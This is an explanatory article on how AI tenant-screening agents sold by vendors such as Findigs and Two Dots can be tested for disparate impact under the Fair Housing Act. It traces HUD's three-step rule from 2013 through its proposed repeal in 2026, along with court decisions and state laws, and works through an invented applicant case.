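# Testing AI screening agents for disparate impact before they are used

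## Screening agents and the three-step test for disparate impact

In tenant screening, a landlord or property manager collects records about a person who has applied to rent a home, then offers a lease, refuses it, or offers it on stricter terms, such as a larger deposit. In the United States, private companies supply most of the records, along with software that scores applicants or applies the landlord's rules to them. Some of these companies now sell AI agents that request missing documents, question applicants and decide on the application.

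The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing because of race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status (chiefly, having children). A landlord can break that law without meaning to. A rule that never mentions race may be unlawful if it excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and the landlord cannot justify it. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and courts decide such claims with a three-step test in which the burden of proof shifts from the plaintiff to the defendant and back.

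A vendor can test a screening agent on thousands of old or invented applications before using it on real applicants, which nobody could do with a leasing clerk. How useful the test is depends on what each side has to prove in a disparate impact case and on what the agent does.

### What screeners check

Most tenant screening files combine a credit report, criminal records, eviction records from landlord-tenant courts, and proof of income. RentGrow (2026), a screening company, listed nearly all of these in a sales proposal, along with month-by-month rent payment history and checks against lists of sex offenders, drug traffickers and terrorists. Newer products also use bank account data. *Don't Let AI Make Your Leasing Decisions* (2026), from the property-software company Entrata, describes an income check that covers twelve months of deposits and another that examines pay stubs for more than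 30 signs of fraud.

Karpinski (2025) writes in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* that screening programs routinely return incorrect, outdated or misleading information, and that landlords disproportionately turn away Black and Latino renters based on it.

### Three degrees of automation

The simplest screening software is a filter. The landlord sets criteria, such as an income of three times the rent and no evictions in the past five years, and the software sorts applicants into accept, conditional or reject. RentGrow's and Entrata's products work this way. Anyone who suspects that a filter shuts out one group can read its criteria and count the people it excludes.

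To produce a score, the vendor builds a statistical model that predicts how likely an applicant is to pay, and the landlord chooses the cut-offs. RealPage (2020), a large supplier of property software, explained in a guide for landlords that its software works out separate results for the AI score and the landlord's fixed criteria, then returns the most stringent one. An applicant whose record calls only for "Approve with Conditions" still gets "Decline" if the score falls in the decline band. An outsider therefore can't tell from a denial alone whether the landlord's rule or the vendor's model produced it.

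A score with a recommendation formally leaves the decision to a person. Karpinski reports a study in which landlords relied on the score more than on the underlying data. Fortune (2024) reports that a landlord rejected Mary Louis, a renter with a housing voucher, because of a score from the company SafeRent. Louis sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid rent on time or early for 16 years, but the management company replied that it could not override the outcome.

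An agent in the full sense would gather the records, question the applicant, decide on the application, and send the letter. Unlike a filter or a score, which uses the file it is given, an agent helps create the file by choosing which document to ask for next, whether to accept an explanation, and when to stop waiting and close the file. Two applicants with the same finances can therefore end up with different files, so a disparity can begin before there is anything to score.

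### What vendors sold in 2025 and 2026

Most products sold as leasing agents do not screen applicants. RealPage's *Meet the AI Workforce* lists its leasing agent's skills as pricing, tours and questions about amenities and policies. On another page, RealPage marked help with applications and screening as "coming soon". *AppFolio Realm-X Leasing Performer* (Heins, 2026) describes an agent that answers calls, texts and emails and books viewings. Some vendors that do offer AI screening keep a person in charge of the outcome. Walsh (2025), writing for the vendor EliseAI in *6 AI Features That Streamline Leasing Processes for Property Management Companies*, says that screening output informs human staff's decisions. Entrata goes further and warns that a qualified person should review every case before a landlord acts against an applicant.

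Two companies come much closer to an agent that decides. In *An automatic yes or no*, Findigs promises to approve, approve with conditions, or decline every application, in a median of 3.4 hours. According to its *Assess the risk, make the call*, landlords set the income multiples, credit thresholds and lookback periods for evictions and crimes, while Findigs supplies risk tiers built from the payment records of more than 500,000 units. Findigs also shares fraud findings across its customers, so a decline for fraud at one landlord follows the applicant to the others.

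It is harder to tell how much people are still involved. Findigs advertises "No manual review, ever" and, directly beneath, specialists who handle complex cases behind the scenes. The company also tells renters, in *How to get approved when your landlord uses AI*, that it keeps a human in the loop for every flagged application. Most likely, Findigs' own staff open some files and the landlord's staff open none.

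The second company, Two Dots, has moved quickly from recommending decisions to making them. In 2025 it offered landlords a "decision recommendation". In January 2026 its *Cut approvals from days to minutes* still described approval and denial recommendations, with human specialists for complex cases. By March its *Meet Evie, Your AI Approval Agent* said 99% of decisions were fully automated, a marketing figure given with no explanation of how the company calculated it.

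Two Dots' *From application to lease in an hour* now describes three packages. Under "Verify", the agent, Evie, collects documents, checks income and looks for fraud, and the landlord's team decides. Under "Approve", Evie decides by applying the landlord's written criteria, and the team handles exceptions. Under "Guaranteed", Two Dots manages the decisions, and its own specialists handle exceptions and appeals. Evie texts and emails applicants at any hour, asks a self-employed barber about payments from clients, and proposes a guarantor or a cheaper unit if the first choice fails. For an extra fee, Evie also sends the lease.

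Two Dots does not say who notifies the applicants it turns down, though its *My Application Was Denied* tells them the decision is final and explains how to dispute it. Boom, a rival, sends the rejection letter automatically, but only after the landlord has decided. No company here documents an agent that takes an application from the first record to the denial letter without human involvement. "Approve" comes closest, but staff handle the exceptions.

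Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who turns someone down over a screening report must send a notice. *Program Requirements and Best Practices Regarding Denial of Admission*, from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, lists what the notice must contain. One required line, which assumes an older division of labor, tells the applicant that the screening company did not make the decision. A landlord probably could not truthfully write that about a service that "manages decisions".

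### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Suppose a landlord requires a credit score of at least 650. If the landlord waives the minimum for white applicants who come close but not for Black applicants who do, that is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race. Now suppose the landlord applies the minimum to everyone, and it excludes 20% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. That is disparate impact, because the same rule harms one group more than the other.

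Applying criteria consistently addresses disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Entrata presents uniform criteria as protection against claims of disparate treatment, and Two Dots describes a customer that halved late payment by enforcing its criteria and ending "improper overrides" by staff. Those are real gains if the overrides were favors. But if a rule excludes some groups more than others, software that always applies it will produce that disparity every time, including in cases where a sympathetic manager would once have made an exception.

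An agent can also commit disparate treatment, for example if a language model is more likely to flag pay stubs as suspicious because of the applicant's name. The distinction matters in court because a business justification can defeat a disparate-impact claim but is no defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

### From *Griggs* to *Inclusive Communities*

The idea of disparate impact came from employment law. Duke Power, an electric utility, had openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job elsewhere in the plant. From 1955 it also required a high school diploma of anyone it hired into the other departments. In 1965, when the job provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company stopped confining Black workers to labor but extended the diploma requirement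 to workers seeking to transfer out of it. New employees who wanted to work outside labor now also had to pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the requirement continued to do the same jobs well.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act applied to such requirements even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black workers only by showing that it was related to job performance. These two elements, an unequal effect and a justification that the employer has to prove, form the core of the later test.

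Congress passed the Fair Housing Act three years before *Griggs*, and lower courts soon applied that decision's reasoning to housing. HUD (2023) says that it, the Justice Department, nine other federal agencies and the federal courts had used this approach, with minor variations, for four decades before HUD wrote it into a rule in 2013. The Supreme Court did not settle whether the Act allowed disparate-impact claims until 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*.

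The plaintiff, a Dallas civil rights group, argued that the way Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing deepened segregation. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. According to *Disparate Impact*, a guide from the National Low Income Housing Coalition, dozens of outside briefs supported each side. Those for Texas warned that liability without intent would discourage reasonable underwriting, zoning and city planning.

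Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five to four, upheld disparate-impact claims under the Act but accepted much of that warning. Two of the opinion's cautions bear directly on software, and the first concerns causation. A claim based on a statistical gap must fail if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy of the defendant's that causes the gap. Kennedy called this a "robust causality requirement", meant to keep defendants from being held liable for disparities they did not create. The Dallas group later lost because the trial court found that it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

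Kennedy also worried that if any racial imbalance could bring a lawsuit, housing providers might protect themselves by using racial quotas to fill units, which would raise serious constitutional questions. When a court finds a violation, it should concentrate on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means. A vendor that finds a gap in a pre-deployment test therefore cannot safely close it by setting different cut-offs for Black and white applicants.

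### The three steps

HUD's rule on disparate impact, which it calls discriminatory effects, is section 100.500 of Title 24 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule was still in force in the summer of 2026, but HUD has proposed to remove it, as it confirmed in an August notice (HUD, 2026). Paragraph (c) assigns the burdens of proof, and the wording below comes from the official online text, eCFR's *Discriminatory effect prohibited*.

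| Step | Who must prove it | What that party must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff | The challenged practice "caused or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect" |
| 2 | Defendant | The practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests" |
| 3 | Plaintiff | Those interests "could be served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect" |

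A plaintiff who succeeds at step one has a prima facie case, which the defendant has to answer. The evidence is mostly statistical. It consists of each group's outcomes under a specific practice and some reason to believe that the practice caused the difference between them. For a landlord who uses a RealPage-style score, this means separating the effect of the score from that of the landlord's own criteria.

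At step two, the defendant's justification "must be supported by evidence and may not be hypothetical or speculative", so a landlord cannot simply assert that tenants with low scores are more likely to miss rent. Its lease records could support that claim if they show that tenants with low scores fell behind more often. A defendant that fails at step two loses before the case reaches step three.

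At step three, the plaintiff must show that a different practice would serve the landlord's purpose with less harm, but the landlord or the vendor usually holds the data and the model that could show this.

The words "predictably will cause" mean that a practice can violate the rule before it has turned anyone away, so long as the plaintiff can prove that the effect will follow. HUD (2013) already covered a practice that "would predictably result in" a discriminatory effect. A vendor's own test, run before release, could serve as such proof. A wide gap in the results shows the vendor what to fix, but if the vendor releases the agent anyway, a future plaintiff can use those results to help prove step one. The regulation prescribes no method of prediction, however, and "will" is a stronger word than "might". If the applicants in the test look nothing like a particular landlord's applicants,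 that landlord would have good grounds to dispute that the test predicts the agent's effect on its own applicants.

### One applicant, three steps

Imagine an applicant, Denise Carter, a Black home health aide who works for three agencies. A landlord's screening agent asks Carter for a pay record from each employer. Two arrive the next day. The third agency is slow, and the record comes on day nine. By then the agent has denied the application, because it closes any incomplete file after seven days. (The seven-day limit is realistic: Two Dots gives it as one of its reasons for denial. The rest of the case, figures included, is invented.)

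Carter sues the landlord. Whether the vendor would also be liable is contested. At step one, Carter's lawyer has to name a specific practice, and "the AI" is too general, so the lawyer names the seven-day limit combined with the demand for a record from every employer. The landlord's files show that this practice ended the applications of 150 out of 1,000 Black applicants and 60 out of 1,000 white applicants, because more of the Black applicants in this market held several jobs at once. If the lawyer had cited only overall approval rates, the landlord could have replied that its credit minimum explained the difference.

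Suppose also that before release, the vendor had tested the seven-day limit on a year of old applications that still had upload times, and had found about the same gap. That result would support a claim that the practice "predictably will cause" the effect. A fair housing group that had the test results could have made its case at step one in the agent's first week, without waiting for 150 denials.

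At step two, the landlord claims an interest in knowing that tenants can afford the rent and in not leaving units empty while applicants look for paperwork. If its lawyers offer only a general worry about fraud, the justification is speculative and Carter wins. In this example, they instead produce lease records showing that tenants with incomplete proof of income fell behind on rent twice as often as other tenants, and accounts showing what an empty unit costs per day, and the court finds the practice necessary.

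Carter must now propose an alternative. The lawyer's expert suggests that the agent accept twelve months of bank deposits in place of a missing pay record, and give anyone who has already sent part of the file fourteen days to complete it. The expert calculates that, on the same 2,000 applications, this version would have ended 70 from Black applicants and 50 from white applicants, cutting the gap from nine percentage points to two. The expert expects no more unpaid rent than before. Units would stand empty for one extra day on average, and the parties would then argue over whether the alternative still serves the landlord's interests despite that delay.

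## How HUD's rule has changed, and what remains without it

Since 2011, HUD has written the three-step test into a rule, rewritten the rule, restored the original and proposed to delete it. A landlord with a good pre-deployment test result would have had a different amount of protection under each version.

To compare them, suppose a vendor tests a scoring agent on 10,000 old applications and has rent records for the applicants who became tenants. No input turns out to be a close stand-in for race. Tenants with low scores missed rent twice as often as tenants with high scores. An outside statistician checks both findings and agrees. However, the agent would have approved 80% of the white applicants and only 60% of the Black applicants. A landlord buys the agent, and a Black applicant whom it turns down sues the landlord. (The example is invented.)

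| Date | What happened | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | HUD proposed its first rule | 76 FR 70911 |
| February 2013 | HUD issued the rule, with the three-step test | 78 FR 11460 |
| October 2016 | HUD refused to exempt insurers | 81 FR 69012 |
| June 2018 | HUD asked for comments on changing the rule | 83 FR 28560 |
| August 2019 | HUD proposed stricter pleading and three defenses for algorithms | 84 FR 42854 |
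| September 2020 | HUD issued a new rule without those three defenses | 85 FR 60288 |
| October 2020 | A federal court blocked the 2020 rule | 496 F. Supp. 3d 600 |
| June 2021 | HUD proposed to return to the 2013 rule | 86 FR 33590 |
| March 2023 | HUD reinstated the 2013 rule | 88 FR 19450 |
| January 2026 | HUD proposed to remove the rule | 91 FR 1475 |
| August 2026 | HUD proposed matching changes for recipients of its funds | FR Doc. 2026-16228 |

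In its January 2026 notice, HUD cites the 2020 rule as 84 FR 42854, but that is the citation for the 2019 proposal. The 2020 rule begins at 85 FR 60288.

### 2013: a test is evidence

HUD counted 96 comments on its 2011 proposal and issued the final rule in February 2013. Under that rule, the vendor's report would have given the landlord some useful evidence but no immunity.

At step one, the finding about stand-ins for race would not have helped the landlord, because the plaintiff only had to show that the practice caused a disparity, whatever its inputs. The approval rates of 80% and 60% would have helped the plaintiff show that. Even equal approval rates in the test would have given the landlord only limited protection, because if the agent later rejected Black applicants more often in real use, those denials would have counted for more than the test.

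At step two, the landlord could have used the rent records, since the rule required a justification backed by evidence, but it would still have had to prove that the score was necessary. A score can predict missed rent without being necessary, for instance if the landlord's income rule already screens out the same people. The report contained nothing for step three because the vendor had not compared the agent with any alternative.

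Home insurers, who also price and refuse customers by predicting risk, wanted more certainty than this. In 2014 a federal court in Illinois told HUD to reconsider the insurers' comments, and in 2016 HUD again refused to exempt them. HUD (2023) later restated its reasons. An insurer seeking an exemption for risk-based factors would have to prove that those factors predict risk, which it must already do at step two. The exemption would therefore spare insurers little work, but it would defeat plaintiffs who could have shown a less discriminatory alternative. HUD had also pointed out that a factor's link to risk can change as behavior and technology change. The vendor's report has the same weakness, because its rent records get older every year.

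### 2019: a test could end the case

After *Inclusive Communities*, opponents of the rule argued that the Supreme Court had narrowed the law and that HUD should follow. The Treasury Department urged HUD in 2017 to reconsider the rule, especially for insurance. In August 2019, HUD proposed a replacement. A plaintiff would have had to allege facts supporting five elements at the very start of the case, before the landlord had to hand over any records:

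1. The practice is "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to achieve a valid interest.
2. A robust causal link connects the practice to the disparate impact.
3. The disparity has an adverse effect on members of a protected group.
4. The disparity is significant.
5. A direct link connects the disparate impact to the plaintiff's own injury.

Under the first element, the plaintiff must argue against a justification that the landlord has not yet given. HUD accepted that plaintiffs will not always know the landlord's reasons. If a practice had no obvious legitimate purpose, the plaintiff could simply allege that, but if it had one on its face, the plaintiff needed facts showing that the practice was arbitrary anyway. Denise Carter, the home health aide in the invented case above, would have needed such facts, because a paperwork deadline has an obvious purpose. The landlord holds the lease records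 that could show whether people who miss the deadline make worse tenants.

HUD also proposed three defenses for a landlord accused of using a model, "such as a risk assessment algorithm", that caused a disparity. A landlord who proved any one of them would have won the case.

- For a no-proxy defense, the landlord would disclose the main factors in the model and show that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait. It would also show that the model predicted credit risk or served a similar valid objective.
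- For an industry-standard defense, the landlord would show that the model came from a recognized third party that sets industry standards. It would also show that it had not chosen the inputs or methods and had used the model as intended.
- For an outside-validation defense, the landlord would show that a neutral third party had analyzed the model and found it accurate, statistically sound and free of close proxies.

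Under this proposal, the first two findings in the vendor's report would have been almost exactly what a no-proxy defense called for, and the statistician's review would have supplied most of what an outside-validation defense required. The gap between the 80% and 60% approval rates would not have mattered, because neither defense required anyone to measure them.

It is less clear how much protection the no-proxy defense would have given. HUD explained that a plaintiff could defeat it by showing that a factor in the model "is correlated with a protected class", which is a much lower bar than showing that the factor is a close proxy. Income, credit scores and eviction records all correlate with race to some degree, so most screening models would have been open to challenge under HUD's explanation, even though most would have been safe under the text of the proposed regulation. HUD never resolved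 the conflict, because it dropped the defense.

The industry-standard defense did not require any testing. HUD reasoned that a landlord who buys a standard model may not know which factors it uses, and so cannot defend them even if they are rational. It added that a judgment against one landlord would stop only that landlord from using the model, while a judgment against the maker would fix the problem for the whole industry. In comments that HUD summarized a year later, critics answered that the defense would give landlords a reason to buy models without checking the results. They also doubted that vendors, who depend on repeat business, would voluntarily disclose disparities. A vendor might even blame the landlord for misusing the model, which could leave the applicant with no one to hold responsible.

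HUD gave a broader reason for all three defenses. It said that models are complicated and can help extend credit to people whom lenders have underserved, so businesses needed guidance on how to defend their models. HUD denied that this amounted to a special exemption. But a landlord whose staff applied a written checklist would have had none of these defenses, even if the checklist turned away the same people as a model.

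HUD also proposed that no one could draw an adverse inference from a landlord's failure to collect data on race or other protected traits. Together with defenses that did not depend on approval rates, this provision would have left a vendor with little legal reason to compare approval rates by race.

### Disparities without proxies

Many commenters objected that a model can produce a large disparity even if it contains no close proxy for race. The earlier example of a landlord who requires a credit score of at least 650 supports their objection. That minimum excludes 20% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, so if 800 white people and 200 Black people apply, it excludes 160 white applicants and 90 Black applicants. Since 64% of the excluded applicants are white, a score below 650 is a poor guide to an applicant's race, and the minimum is not a close proxy in any ordinary sense.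 It still excludes Black applicants at more than twice the rate of white applicants.

Commenters said a search for proxies could miss disparities in other ways. Inputs that each look neutral can reveal race when a model combines them, and a system that learns from data may find such combinations without anyone intending it. What counts as a close proxy can change over time. The proposal also covered only proxies that the model relied on "in any material part", so a close proxy with a small weight might have passed.

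The choice of what to predict can cause a disparity too. New America's Open Technology Institute's *Comments on HUD Proposed Rule FR 6111 P 02* cited a program that selected patients for extra medical care. Because its designers had focused on cost, the program underestimated the health risks of Black patients and enrolled too few of them. A reviewer who only checked whether the inputs were stand-ins for race could easily have missed this problem.

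Some commenters asked whether a model had to be validated before its first use or could be validated afterward, which HUD's proposed text did not specify. If later validation counted, a landlord might use an untested screening agent for a year, commission a favorable review once someone sued, and then claim a complete defense.

HUD conceded most of this. In the final rule of September 2020, it wrote that the three defenses "would likely have been unnecessarily broad in their effect" and that it was premature to address algorithms more directly. It had decided to look at a model's results, though not the approval rate, instead of its inputs, so that no one would need to argue about which factors were proxies.

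### 2020: a test of outcomes

The 2020 rule changed the burdens of proof in ways that would have made any test report more useful to a landlord's defense. At step two, the landlord only had to produce evidence that a practice "advances a valid interest", rather than prove that it was necessary. The vendor's finding about missed rent would almost certainly have been enough. At step three, the plaintiff's alternative had to be equally effective and could not impose "materially greater costs". Carter's proposal left units empty for one extra day on average, and a landlord could have argued that this alone ruled it out.

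In place of the three algorithm defenses, HUD added one for practices that predict an outcome. The landlord had to show that predicting the outcome served a valid interest, and that the predicted outcome "does not or would not have a disparate impact" on a protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it. HUD explained this with an example about loans. If a lender holds one group to an unnecessarily strict standard, the members of that group who do get loans should default less often than other borrowers. If they default at least as often, the standard was not too strict.

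The vendor could have met this with one more calculation from its rent records, comparing how often Black and white tenants with passing scores missed rent. The plaintiff could still have won by showing that a less discriminatory practice would produce the same outcome without materially greater costs. *HUD issues final rule on disparate impact* (2020), by CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, concluded that a challenge to a scoring model would ultimately depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict as well.

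HUD's reasoning about defaults has a serious flaw, because its comparison can clear a model that is too strict with one group. Suppose a model overstates the risk of applicants with short credit histories, who in this market are more often Black. In effect, it accepts white applicants with up to a 20% true chance of missing rent, but Black applicants only up to 15%.

| Tenants accepted | With a 2% chance of missing rent | With a higher chance | Expected to miss rent |
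|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 white tenants | 900 | 100, at 20% each | 38 |
| 1,000 Black tenants | 500 | 500, at 15% each | 85 |

The Black tenants miss rent more than twice as often as the white tenants, so under HUD's comparison the model does not look too strict with Black applicants. Yet it turned away Black applicants with an 18% chance of missing rent while accepting white applicants with the same chance. The comparison does not show this because each group's average depends mostly on how many very safe applicants it contains. A tester has to look at applicants close to the cut-off to find out whether the standard is too strict.

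The 2020 rule would also have reduced the legal risk of a bad test result. HUD removed the language that let plaintiffs challenge a practice that would "predictably" cause a disparity, so a fair housing group that obtained the vendor's report would have had to wait for the agent to start rejecting people before suing.

### The injunction and the return to the 2013 rule

Fair housing organizations sued HUD in Massachusetts, California and Connecticut. On October 25, 2020, the day before the rule was to take effect, the federal court in Massachusetts issued a preliminary injunction against it. According to HUD, the court found at this preliminary stage that several of the changes, including the outcome-prediction defense and the new step three, risked "effectively neutering" disparate-impact liability and were likely unsupported by *Inclusive Communities* or other decisions. The rule never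 took effect, so no landlord could use the outcome-prediction defense.

The Biden administration took office three months later, and in June 2021 HUD proposed restoring the 2013 rule. It objected that the outcome-prediction defense would in practice exempt most insurance practices and many other practices that rely on predictions, such as lending. It also thought the defense would require comparisons that its experience had shown to be inappropriate. HUD did not say which comparisons it meant, but the rent example above gives one reason to share the concern. HUD also objected to the pleading rules, noting that plaintiffs in the leading disparate-impact cases had learned why a policy was arbitrary only after the defendants handed over their records, so those cases would have failed at the start under the 2020 rule.

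HUD received 10,113 comments and reinstated the 2013 rule in March 2023, effective May 1, according to HUD (2023). This time it directly addressed testing, after some commenters asked for protection for lenders that collect demographic data to test themselves. HUD replied that it would not absolve a lender merely because the lender had run a test, since that would hand the government's job of enforcing the Act to the regulated companies. The Act already stops HUD from obtaining certain self-test results when it investigates a lender, but the lender remains liable if its practices break the law. HUD described that privilege as one for lenders, so a landlord or tenant-screening vendor should not assume that it covers them.

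HUD did not require anyone to test or to collect data on race, but it warned that businesses can often foresee a disparity without such data. For example, public statistics show that Black and Hispanic people are arrested, convicted and imprisoned at disproportionate rates nationwide, so a landlord can foresee that a rule based on criminal records is likely to have a discriminatory effect. Avoiding testing therefore helps a vendor less than it might hope, because a plaintiff can use the same statistics to argue that the effect was predictable.

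Some commenters wanted HUD to permanently remove "predictably" from the rule. They argued that the "robust causality" required by *Inclusive Communities* means the harm must already have happened. HUD answered that the Fair Housing Act protects people who believe they will be harmed by discrimination that is "about to occur", and authorizes courts to act before it does. HUD read the Supreme Court as requiring a link between a policy and a disparity, but not requiring anyone to wait for the disparity to appear. HUD's argument is stronger because the phrase "about to occur" is in the statute. Under the reinstated rule, a plaintiff can again use the vendor's figures of 80% and 60% before the agent has rejected anyone.

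HUD also rejected a request for a defense that would end the case once a defendant proved that its practice tracked risk. It reasoned that defendants can already offer that proof at step two, and that removing step three would free them from having to adopt a less discriminatory practice that works. A vendor that wants its test to provide evidence for step three as well would have to test alternatives.

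### 2026: the proposal to remove the rule

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete section 100.500 without replacing it. The proposal would also delete a sentence elsewhere in HUD's regulations confirming that a discriminatory effect can establish a violation. HUD relied mainly on a presidential order and a Supreme Court decision.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to review regulations that impose it. The order asserts that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. That poorly describes HUD's rule, under which a plaintiff has to connect the difference to a particular practice and a defendant can then justify the practice.

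In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and may not simply defer to an agency's reading. HUD concluded that its disparate-impact rules no longer carry special weight in court and that judges should settle the questions the rules had covered. This explains why a court might disregard the rule, but it doesn't show that HUD had the law wrong. HUD also said the regulation no longer reflects current case law, but it didn't name a decision that had superseded the three-step test.

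HUD allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual minimum of 60, partly on the grounds that removing the rule would not "affect any rights or obligations". If that is right, the repeal's only effect on a landlord is some uncertainty about which test a court will use.

In August 2026 HUD also proposed to delete the provisions of its Title VI regulations that forbid recipients of federal money to use criteria with a discriminatory effect. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, such as public housing. Without those provisions, a housing authority that uses a screening agent would no longer have to answer to HUD under Title VI for an unintended disparity, but it would still have to comply with the Fair Housing Act.

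The change to Title VI would have a greater effect than the change to the fair housing rule. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. That left only federal agencies to enforce the ban on discriminatory effects, so once an agency deletes its ban, no one can enforce it. The Justice Department deleted its ban in December 2025. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule deleting the health department's ban.

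HUD's view of testing also changed. In 2019 it offered landlords a complete defense if they could produce the right kind of analysis. In the August notice it counted the cost of "conducting an impact analysis" among the burdens that disparate-impact liability places on recipients, and argued that searching for disparities pushes them toward decisions based on race.

HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by mid-September 2026. The 60-day comment period on the August notice ran until October 9, so a final rule covering both proposals could come only after that. Anyone who plans to rely on section 100.500 should first check that it is still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

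### What repeal would leave in place

HUD can't repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court based disparate-impact liability on the words of the Act, including its ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. It also relied on Congress's decision to amend the Act in 1988 without disturbing the lower-court decisions that had accepted such claims. HUD wrote in 2023 that liability comes from the statute and that the rule only supplies a framework for weighing the evidence.

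Repeal would remove that framework. Texas had asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims and what burdens of proof apply to them, but the Court agreed to hear only the first question. Without HUD's rule, each federal appeals court would look to its own earlier decisions, which differed before 2013. Many courts used a three-step test like HUD's. The Seventh Circuit weighed four factors together. The Sixth and Tenth Circuits combined the two approaches, while the Fourth used one test for public defendants and another for private ones.

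Courts have also disagreed about what *Inclusive Communities* changed. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, concluded that the Supreme Court had implicitly adopted HUD's three-step approach, and the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, applied the same steps. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided that the Court had "announced a more demanding test", especially on causation.

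The effect of the vendor's report would therefore depend on the court. In a court that keeps the three steps, the report would have about the same effect as under the 2013 rule. In the Fifth Circuit, the landlord might win on causation without it. In a court that weighs several factors, including any sign of intent, the landlord might do worse if it had seen the gap between 80% and 60% and bought the agent anyway.

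Repealing HUD's rule could hurt some landlords. In 1988 the Second Circuit required defendants to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would serve their purpose. It moved that burden to plaintiffs in 2016, partly out of deference to HUD's rule. *Loper Bright* did not overturn earlier decisions based on deference, so the 2016 ruling still stands. But if HUD removes the rule, a plaintiff could argue that the burden should return to defendants. If a court agreed, a New York landlord would need its own evidence about alternatives, which a vendor that had tested several versions of its agent could supply.

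The larger practical loss is probably in enforcement. An applicant can file a complaint with HUD for free, and HUD can investigate and bring charges. But HUD is under orders to eliminate disparate-impact liability, so it is unlikely to pursue many complaints about a neutral scoring model. That leaves enforcement to the states and to private lawsuits, which are expensive when they require statistical experts.

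### State law and testing

States have their own civil rights laws, which HUD's repeal would not affect. Some state officials have also paid closer attention to testing than HUD did.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used an AI model to decide on applications. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test the model for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Under the settlement, Earnest agreed to set up a system for governing and testing its models. The case was about credit, and no court ruled on the allegations, so it does not establish that a landlord breaks the law by using an untested agent. But the attorney general treated the failure to test as part of the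 wrongdoing, which HUD's rules had never done.

California comes closest to specifying how testing counts in a legal challenge. Under employment regulations that took effect in October 2025, both the presence and the absence of anti-bias testing are relevant when someone challenges an automated hiring tool. A court or agency can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Under that approach, the quality of the vendor's report would count for something, but the plaintiff would ask what anyone had done about the 20-point gap. These regulations apply to employers, but California has separate disparate-impact regulations for housing that do not depend on HUD's.

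New Jersey relies on the threat of liability. Its civil rights agency said in January 2025 guidance that the state's Law Against Discrimination covers disparate impact from automated tools, even those built by another company. In December 2025, the state adopted rules for analyzing disparate-impact claims. Landlords there can't defend themselves on the grounds that a vendor built the tool, as HUD's 2019 proposal would have allowed, so they have good reason to ask for test results before buying one.

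Colorado passed the most far-reaching law in 2024, covering AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about housing. Companies using such systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and complete regular impact assessments. A company that followed the law's requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, and further changes were under discussion in early 2026. The text may have changed since, so vendors would need to check the current version before relying on the presumption.

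On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on civil rights enforcement. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), they affirmed that federal and state protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, and said they would continue to enforce them. Such guidance creates no new duty to test, but officials in those states may still ask vendors about disparities if HUD stops doing so.

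## Who and what caused the denial

In any court, a plaintiff at step one has to name the practice that caused the disparity and show that the defendant caused the denial. Both are fairly easy when a leasing clerk applies the landlord's own rule. With a screening agent, one company builds the software, others supply the records, and the landlord chooses the settings, so each can blame the others.

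### Why the plaintiff has to name a practice

If a landlord approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, the reason might be an income minimum, a vendor's score, errors in eviction records, or all three. Until the plaintiff identifies the cause, the landlord doesn't know what it has to justify at step two, and nobody can propose an alternative at step three.

The Supreme Court developed this requirement in employment cases, where it made plaintiffs responsible for "isolating and identifying the specific" practices behind a disparity. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied those words to housing in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), a case about a tenant-screening vendor.

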